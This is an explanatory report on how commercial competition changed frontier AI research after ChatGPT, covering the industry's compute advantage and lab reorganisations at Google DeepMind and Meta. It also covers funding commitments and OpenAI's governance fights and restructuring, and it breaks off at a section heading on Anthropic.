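# How commercial competition has reshaped frontier AI research since 2022

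## How was AI research organised before ChatGPT?

Frontier AI research means designing, training and testing the most capable AI systems of the time. For decades, both universities and companies did this research. During the 2010s the leading work moved to a few corporate laboratories, which mostly let their researchers publish. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, those laboratories and some newer ones have competed for customers, capital and staff.

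An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using numerical weights (also called parameters) that are set during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models, either independently, like OpenAI, or as part of a larger company, like Google DeepMind. Capability is hard to rank, so researchers often rank models by training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI, whose *AI Models* database covers more than 3,500 systems, counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

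### From university departments to company labs

The organisation of AI research before ChatGPT dates from about 2012, when deep learning, a method that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, unexpectedly began to outperform other techniques. The people who understood it worked in universities, so companies recruited them there. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* dates the wider shift of AI research out of universities from that sale.

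Google already had a deep-learning group, Google Brain. In January 2014 it confirmed that it was also buying DeepMind, a British start-up, for a reported $400 million to $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind then hired all seven founders of two Oxford spin-offs. Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind* reported that three of them were professors who kept joint posts at the university, and that Google promised Oxford a substantial contribution.

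Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013, and by its fifth birthday it had offices in eight cities. Here too, researchers could work for a company and a university at the same time. Facebook (2018) described dual affiliation as common across FAIR and said that it often gave money and hardware to particular universities. Even so, researchers moved mostly from universities to companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift toward the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020.

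OpenAI was founded in December 2015 in objection to commercial influence over AI research. Fortune (2015), covering the launch, wrote that researchers often shared their work in papers but that commercial interests ultimately guided it. OpenAI was to be a nonprofit with no need to earn a return. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

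But OpenAI was less unusual in publishing its research than its founders' worries suggest. Hemmadi (2024) reports in *Publish or profit* that American technology firms that hired academics in the mid-2010s let them keep publishing. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". He was looking back from 2024, and the evidence on which papers the companies chose to publish suggests that his account is too generous.

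### What a company gained by publishing

Companies that publish their research also help their rivals, and *Why do firms publish* (2022) is a systematic review of why they do it anyway. In AI, the most direct reason was recruitment. Scientists build their reputations on work that others read and use, and LeCun, in an interview for TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), said that the best ones would not join a lab that forbade them to talk about their work.

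In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications from the US AI industry. To test whether demand for specialists caused firms to publish, Ahmed used differences in firms' exposure to AI, which affect how many AI specialists they want but do not directly affect how many papers they publish. Firms that recruited harder published more, mostly in the fields where they were hiring. They also held back some research, and the papers they did publish were less commercially valuable. A lab could therefore publish constantly, and its staff could honestly remember it as open, while it withheld the results that mattered most to the business.

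*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists several other reasons for companies to publish, including impressing investors and customers and preventing competitors from patenting an idea by disclosing it first. CSET's *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML* found that nearly all the major corporate labs published far fewer machine-learning papers than universities did, but that their papers drew significantly more citations.

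Releasing tools also brought companies free labour. Outsiders found bugs and added improvements, and new recruits arrived already knowing the software. PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, started as a small project by a handful of FAIR researchers. Less than two years after announcing it at the beginning of 2017, Facebook could call it the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Google benefited in a similar way from BERT, a language model it released in 2018 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters. (An open-source model, as defined in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also comes with other essential parts, such as its code and training data, on terms that leave people free to use, change and share it.) Besiroglu and colleagues found that by 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS,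 one of the field's main conferences, studied BERT or experimented on it. These made up about 3% of the conference, and much of the work was research on a Google product that Google didn't pay for.

LeCun was not worried that rivals would steal Facebook's research. He told TNW that Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of or behind Google on any one technique, and that the main problem was that nobody yet had the science for the products Facebook wanted to build. A rival that copied the research would also lack Facebook's ability to put it into Facebook's services. This is a good argument for a company that uses AI to run a social network, but a much weaker one for a company whose product is the model.

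Google learned that publishing its research could help competitors. Its researchers published the transformer, a neural-network design, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the language models behind ChatGPT.

The labs of the 2010s were still rivals, but they competed to publish first, and that kind of rivalry speeds up publication. They did this by posting preprints, which are papers put online before (or without) peer review. In 2014 FAIR posted a preprint on memory networks, which let a model store facts and answer questions about them. DeepMind had been working on a very similar idea and posted its own paper three days later. LeCun recalled that it did so to avoid being completely scooped.

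### Why larger models favoured firms with data centres

As researchers kept publishing, their experiments were getting more expensive. Models improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more parameters and more data, a pattern described by what researchers call scaling laws, but both required more computing. Training compute doubled every six months on average from the early 2010s, according to figures that Besiroglu and colleagues cite, compared with every two years under Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips. Over a decade, the faster rate multiplies compute by about a million and the slower one by 32. Better chips could therefore supply only a small part of the growth, and the rest had to come from running many more of them for longer.

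*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the training costs of 41 models that had been in the top ten by training compute. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost would increase about 190-fold in six years.

Chips keep some of their value after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. This difference affected who could afford to take part, because a cloud company that can reuse the machines bears a cost closer to the smaller figure, while a university would have to find the larger sum or rent. Estimates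 based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average as those for owned hardware.

Research staff were also a large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, from first experiments to finished product. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including their equity, and electricity for at most 6%. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Training costs grew faster because staff costs rose and training runs became longer.

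Closing the gap would have taken engineers as well as money. A large cluster needs people who can split one model across many chips and repair the failures that interrupt a run, and a doctoral student working alone or in a small team rarely had such colleagues. Corporate researchers often did, since several of the leading groups belonged to cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) or had partnerships with them. Some of the difference also came from what researchers chose to study. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing. Yet even across 2,333 papers from the same conference, NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of teams without them.

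In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) had already named unequal access to computing power the "compute divide", and they found that it also separated elite universities from the rest. Large firms and elite universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences after 2012, while mid- and lower-ranked universities lost ground.

OpenAI, which had set out to do without investors, best illustrates the pressure. In March 2019 it created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI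 will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, called this petty cash compared with what the lab thought it needed; the headline is almost a direct quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was raising this money before it had a commercial product, and it said that it was not working on one.

### How far ahead industry was by 2022

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift. The figures below come from *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a policy version of the same work published by Brookings. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models.

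| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Benchmarks, out of 20, on which industry had the leading model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

"Largest" means having the most parameters, as Eastwood notes in *Study*, an MIT summary of the paper. The three researchers took the ten largest models of each year and averaged over three years, so the 96% figure covers a very small group of systems. The PhD figures come from North American universities and span sixteen years, which Eastwood rounds to "two decades". Public funding was far too small to counter industry's pull. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019, roughly what US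 federal agencies outside defence allocated to all AI research in 2021.

In 2020, more than 60% of papers at the leading conferences still had no industry author. Universities continued to produce most of the field's literature, but they no longer led frontier research.

Parameter counts only approximate computing power, but a direct measure of compute gives much the same result. Besiroglu and colleagues examined the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, and found that academic labs produced about 65% of them in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry teams working alone produced around 81% in 2022. Chinese institutions were a partial exception, because government-sponsored labs there gave researchers unusually large amounts of money and computing power.

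More recent figures usually concern "notable" models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%. One came from academia, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and two from elsewhere. The difference between this share and the 96% for 2021 does not show that industry's share fell, because the earlier figure covers the largest models, ranked by a single number. Epoch AI labels a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered more than 5,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost enough to train (at least $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is more). Its staff can also add models at their discretion. A small university model can therefore get onto the list, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is selected by hand and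 is not a census.

The label probably favours companies slightly in the latest year. Citations might be the easiest way for an academic model to qualify, but a model released in 2025 has had little time to collect the 5,000 it needs, whereas a large training budget or a million users can qualify a model at once. Correcting for this would not change the comparison much, because the count is 87 models to one.

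Industry's takeover of frontier AI research was nearly complete by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so rivalry over chatbots cannot explain it. The open question is how competition affected the companies already in the lead, including whether the arrangement that had kept their researchers publishing could last once the models themselves were for sale.

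## How did large companies reorganise their labs?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had two leading AI labs, each training its own large language models on Google's chips. Google Brain belonged to the company's research division in California. DeepMind, in London, had its own chief executive, co-founder Demis Hassabis, and considerable independence. Meta had one lab, FAIR, whose researchers largely chose their own problems. By the end of 2026, Google had merged its two labs and put the combined lab under an executive with a reputation for getting models into products. Meta had put FAIR inside a larger organisation whose main job was to build competitive models.

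### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the alarm to fear for Google's search business. Google earns much of its money from advertisements around search results, and people have less reason to look at those results if a chatbot answers their questions directly. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report that draws on seven people with knowledge of Google's models, says that Sergey Brin, a co-founder who no longer held an executive post, began rallying the staff.

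On 20 April 2023, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that Brain and DeepMind would merge into one unit, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. TIME described this as a reaction to ChatGPT. Hassabis gave staff other reasons in a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day. He wrote that building more capable AI safely required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making, and that the new unit would combine the two labs' talent with Google's computing power. He didn't mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or any other rival. He did write that he, Pichai and two other executives had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", so some of the groundwork probably dates from the winter of the code red.

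The new structure had senior leaders for both product and research. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership and reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a computer scientist who had been at DeepMind since 2012. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research, with members from across the merged organisations.

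Merging also had a technical rationale, though it is only implied in the memo. With training compute doubling about every six months, a company that splits its chips evenly between two competing models leaves each roughly six months behind the single model it could have trained. Having two labs gave Google two chances at a discovery when they mainly produced papers, but a second training effort was harder to justify once Google needed a model to compete with GPT-4.

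### DeepMind becomes the maker of Gemini

The merged lab's main project was Gemini, the family of models that Google now builds into its products. Jeff Dean, a veteran Google engineer, and Oriol Vinyals were its original technical co-leads. Hassabis started the project in 2023 and soon passed its management to deputies, two of Cai's sources said. DeepMind continued to pursue a wider range of research than its rivals, but Google kept tying the lab more closely to its products.

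In October 2024 Google moved the team that makes the Gemini app into DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave three reasons: the people training the models would get user feedback sooner, new models would reach the app faster, and post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) would be more efficient. At the end of that year Pichai told staff that scaling the app for consumers would be "our biggest focus next year" and that there was a gap to close (Fortune, 2024).

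Pichai then created the post of chief AI architect for Kavukcuoglu, who was by then DeepMind's chief technology officer and kept that job. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) dates the appointment to June 2025 and says he would report directly to Pichai. At the time, Semafor observed, Google had come from behind to lead on some important benchmarks and was under pressure to turn those results into successful products. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Over the following months, four of Cai's sources said, some DeepMind leaders lost influence while he became the central figure in deciding where Gemini went.

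Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat all its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google's lead was short. In April 2026 Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, and Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model by the start of August.

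DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delay on coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 the company had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were working on models that write software and carry out tasks. Cai's sources also said that computing capacity was short and that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left less of it for coding. The merger had ended the rivalry between Brain and DeepMind, but three years later people within Gemini were competing for chips.

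### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that uses AI to find drugs. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as a senior vice-president under Pichai. He took charge of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the memos quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

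Dean, by then chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left the same day after 27 years at Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests). Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, went with him. Google invested in the new company and became its cloud provider. A spokesperson told Axios that the departures had no connection with Hassabis's change of role (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

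In his memo, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, was close, and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. The other two memos emphasised speed more. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Pichai as writing that "we have to accelerate all this work" and Kavukcuoglu as writing that the lab must operate "with absolute intention and velocity". Google did not link the change to delays in its models.

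Many DeepMind employees thought they were losing their independence. Three engineers told Nolan that a lab without its own chief executive was being partly absorbed into the rest of the company. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". According to two of Cai's sources, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole unit on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into corporate Google. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

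The denial is weakest on who makes the decisions. Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai, would have the final say on major matters at DeepMind. Hassabis staying in London would not change that. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* also describes power moving to California, citing a dozen current and former staff and other people familiar with the company. Some of these anonymous sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the outlets' source counts can't be added together, and upset employees are more likely to call a reporter. Still, the change of title and the new responsibilities are in Google's own memos.

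Research autonomy is harder to judge. Three sources told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had rare freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. It had told staff that day-to-day work in the lab would stay the same, which was probably true for people already working on Gemini, since Kavukcuoglu had overseen its development for more than a year.

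### Meta puts research under a product effort

FAIR lost its standing to product teams earlier than DeepMind did. In February 2023 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a product group for generative AI. FAIR researchers had built the first version of Llama, Meta's main language model, but the product group took over the later versions. That left FAIR with its long-term research and without the project that mattered most to the company.

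Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. At the end of June, Zuckerberg combined the product teams, FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the training-data company Scale AI, in charge of it and made him Meta's chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how the organisation grew out of a single phone call between the two men. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

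That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the organisation, from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not from Wang's new lab. A month later LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced that he would leave to start a company, partly for scientific reasons. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was now spending most of its effort on them.

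Wang was still chief AI officer in late November 2026, when ANI (2026) reported his call for the industry to rethink how it develops advanced systems. Superintelligence Labs remains the centre of Meta's AI work, and Meta bought Conductor, a start-up whose AI coding app runs agents in parallel, for that organisation in November (Dina, 2026). Research still has a leader, Dawn Song, who was appointed vice-president of AI research in June. Song described the next frontier as "economically valuable" AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own (Hale, 2026). This commercial emphasis would have been unusual in a description of FAIR's purpose in 2018.

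Meta has kept reorganising the rest of its structure, which also includes an Applied AI division. *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in September the company asked some staff who no longer managed anyone to return to managing. A few weeks earlier, Shanklin (2026) had reported in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that Meta dropped a plan to lay off thousands of people because the AI wasn't good enough.

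### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. The merger connected xAI to a much larger business but did not combine rival research teams. Musk justified it with a plan for data centres in orbit.

Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and was slower to build its own. In March 2024 it formed a division called Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and in November 2025 it added a superintelligence team. Suleyman was still the division's chief executive in August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the company's model-building and chip-design teams under one executive, Peter DeSantis, who reports to him.

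### The steps that recur

Google and Meta each brought separate AI teams under one leader, then concentrated on a flagship family of models. Google's was Gemini, while Meta replaced Llama with Muse, a family of models and an assistant. Muse mattered enough that Andrew Tulloch, a senior researcher, delayed leaving Meta until its release, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). A single family gives every product team the same model to build on, but it also means a wrong guess about what customers want does more harm, as Google found with coding.

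The leader of a flagship project needs authority outside the lab because other parts of the company compete for the same computing power. Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), have to serve model training, consumer products and Google Cloud's customers, who rent computing power. DeepMind and the cloud division had been at odds over their shares. One of Cai's sources said senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease this. He had been their main contact at DeepMind even before he moved to California. 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report on an interview with Kavukcuoglu, notes that he is still chief AI architect and that holding both jobs helps him balance internal claims on the chips. Amazon similarly put chips and models under DeSantis when it reorganised.

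Both companies also brought work on their flagship models closer to the chief executive. Zuckerberg appointed Wang directly. At Google the reporting line was already short, because Hassabis ran DeepMind under Pichai and Kavukcuoglu had reported to Pichai since 2025 in his second job. In August 2026, the person responsible for Gemini ceased to have another chief executive above him at the lab. Brin had no executive title, but he used his position as co-founder to push resources toward work he favoured, including recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to improve AI).

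### How closely the dates follow rivals' releases

If competition drove these changes, they should tend to come after a rival's success. The table sets each one beside the most plausible prompt.

| Change | Rival's release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Google's code red, December 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | A few weeks |
| Meta's generative AI group, February 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Three months |
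| Merger of Brain and DeepMind, April 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022; GPT-4, March 2023 | Twenty weeks; five weeks |
| Google's chief AI architect, June 2025 | None obvious | n/a |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, January 2025 | Five months |
| OpenAI's code red, late 2025 | Gemini 3, November 2025 | A few weeks |
| xAI's move into SpaceX, February 2026 | None obvious | n/a |
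| Google's change of leadership, August 2026 | Claude Mythos preview, April 2026 | Four months |

Companies raised alarms within weeks, which makes sense because a chief executive can do so in an afternoon. Changes of structure that had a plausible prompt followed it by three to five months. It is easy to read too much into this timing, because half a dozen frontier labs each release several models a year, so almost any date falls soon after a release. Anyone compiling such a table also already knows which releases turned out to matter. Companies also reorganise to sell what they already have or to raise money, as the two rows without a prompt suggest.

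The dates of these reorganisations fit a company's own disappointments better than pressure from rivals. Meta created Superintelligence Labs less than three months after releasing Llama 4, and Google changed DeepMind's leadership within weeks of missing a second target date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is underperforming, the company usually responds with "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of computing power. Rivals still matter, because a model disappoints only by comparison with the others on sale.

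### Whether reorganising restored a lead

After the merger, Google took about two years to lead on some important benchmarks and 31 months to lead overall, with Gemini 3. It fell behind again within months. Four of Cai's sources blamed this on the structural problems that had held Google back before, and thought its bureaucracy still made it slower to release models than smaller rivals.

By August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had zero chance of returning to the state of the art. Gemini researchers stuck the report on their desks. Google then released four versions of Gemini 4 in about 50 days. In November it retook first place on an AI leaderboard, according to 财联社, though the same article describes Anthropic as the leader Google was challenging across the industry's benchmarks.

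Most of the decisions behind the recovery seem to have come before the August reshuffle. Google said that it had begun training Gemini 4 before August, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in the memo announcing that he was stepping aside. In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported Kavukcuoglu saying that it was almost ready. He said in November that the important bets dated from six or seven months earlier, in April or May, around the time of Brin's town hall. Kavukcuoglu was already running Gemini then, and the August changes gave him a title and a clearer line of authority. The models that Google starts training under the new structure will be better evidence of whether it helps.

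Meta's record is mixed as well. In August 2026, a year after Zuckerberg created Superintelligence Labs, the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model above Google's best released model. This was a real improvement on Llama 4, but Google's better model was late, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead of both companies.

Some research without an immediate product continued after the reorganisations. Isomorphic Labs survived each change at Google, and Hassabis still runs it. DeepMind also kept working on world models, which are systems that simulate an environment. Hassabis is said to value this work more than Google's commercial position would suggest. One such system, Genie 4, generates interactive virtual worlds. 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese article whose title calls DeepMind an "AI product factory", lists Genie 4 among the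 lab's releases of the preceding weeks, alongside coding tools, voice software and a service for hosting agents.

As that list suggests, science continued where it had its own company, as at Isomorphic, or could become a product, as with Genie. The leaders who left in August had managed the researchers with the most freedom to pursue work of neither kind. Dean told the *New York Times* that Discovery Loop, unlike a public company such as Google, might make decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests.

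## Who pays for frontier research, and who controls it?

Google and Meta can pay for frontier research out of advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business when they started, so they turned to investors, several of which also sell them chips or cloud computing. Both labs chose unusual legal structures to keep their funders from controlling how they used the money. Whether these structures work becomes clear when a lab and its funders disagree, which has happened in public only a few times.

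### Why labs pay for computing power years ahead

A frontier lab spends its money mainly on chips, the data centres that house them, electricity and staff. Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates cover only the development of a model. A lab with customers also needs chips to run the model for them, and this cost rises with sales.

The lab can rent those chips at short notice or sign a contract for several years. Anthropic said that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A long contract also makes it easier for the supplier to borrow money for a building, because the building already has a customer.

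Data centres take a long time to plan, build and connect to the grid, so a lab has to order capacity for future demand, which is very hard to forecast. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had ordered only the capacity its 2025 revenue could pay for, it would have had to turn away most of the business it later won, and those customers could have gone to OpenAI or Google the same day.

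Anthropic still ran short of compute and had to buy more at the higher price. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute. But it also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and without those it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The effect of computing costs is clearer in its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay and fell from 19% to 15%.

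Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the reason.

By the end of that quarter, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute. Including those payments raises the figure to more than 15 years of revenue.

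The ratio of about 13 shows how much growth Anthropic is counting on. The payments fall due over many years, and revenue had just grown twelvefold in one year. If revenue doubled and then stopped growing, the ratio would be about six and a half, and Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and all its other costs out of the same money.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about a sixth of what it had promised to spend. It had used little of its investors' money by then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed reading of the company's securities filing, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Mowshowitz thought it would need still more computing power. Most of the financial risk therefore lies in the contracts Anthropic has signed, not in the losses it has already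 made.

The large technology companies also spend in advance, mostly with money from their other businesses. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips). Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Much of this is not for frontier research, because the same data centres run search, advertising and cloud services. But it lets these companies give a research team a very large cluster without asking an outside investor.

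### OpenAI's board against its funders

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the capped-profit arm set up in 2019, and the board's first duty was to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft followed its first $1 billion with a reported $10 billion in January 2023, and its commitments eventually reached about $13 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it got a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and a very large customer for its Azure cloud service.

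On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

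OpenAI announced late on 21 November that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, though it found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But if the directors had held out, they might have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft, a funder with no votes on the board, had more influence over the outcome than the directors did. It already had rights to the technology and supplied the computing power, so it could plausibly have continued the work elsewhere.

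Investors then pressed OpenAI to change its legal structure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 on terms that let it invest less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

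OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Microsoft valued its own at about $135 billion. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

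Investors gained the most from the end of the profit cap. If OpenAI became immensely profitable, the cap would have left most of the gains to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now shares them in proportion to its stock, apart from the warrant. In return, it has an asset it can value and sell. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

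The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. These formal powers are strong, but nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the foundation would have to overrule decisions made by mostly the same people.

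### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plan to list

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI and Sam Altman had abandoned the charitable purpose he had donated to support. He withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court in August. In March 2025 he failed to get an order stopping the conversion while the case continued, and in May 2026 a jury rejected the suit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the suit's value at $150 billion.

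The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place. Musk had a conflict of interest in defending the old one, because by then he owned a competing lab that would have benefited from OpenAI's difficulties. A donor without a rival business might have had less self-interested motives, but would probably have struggled to pay for the case.

The following month, OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the document that US regulators require before an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It was by then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*, OpenAI announced the filing because it expected a leak, and it had not decided on the timing of the IPO. Public shareholders would own part of a company whose directors the foundation can replace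 at any time.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

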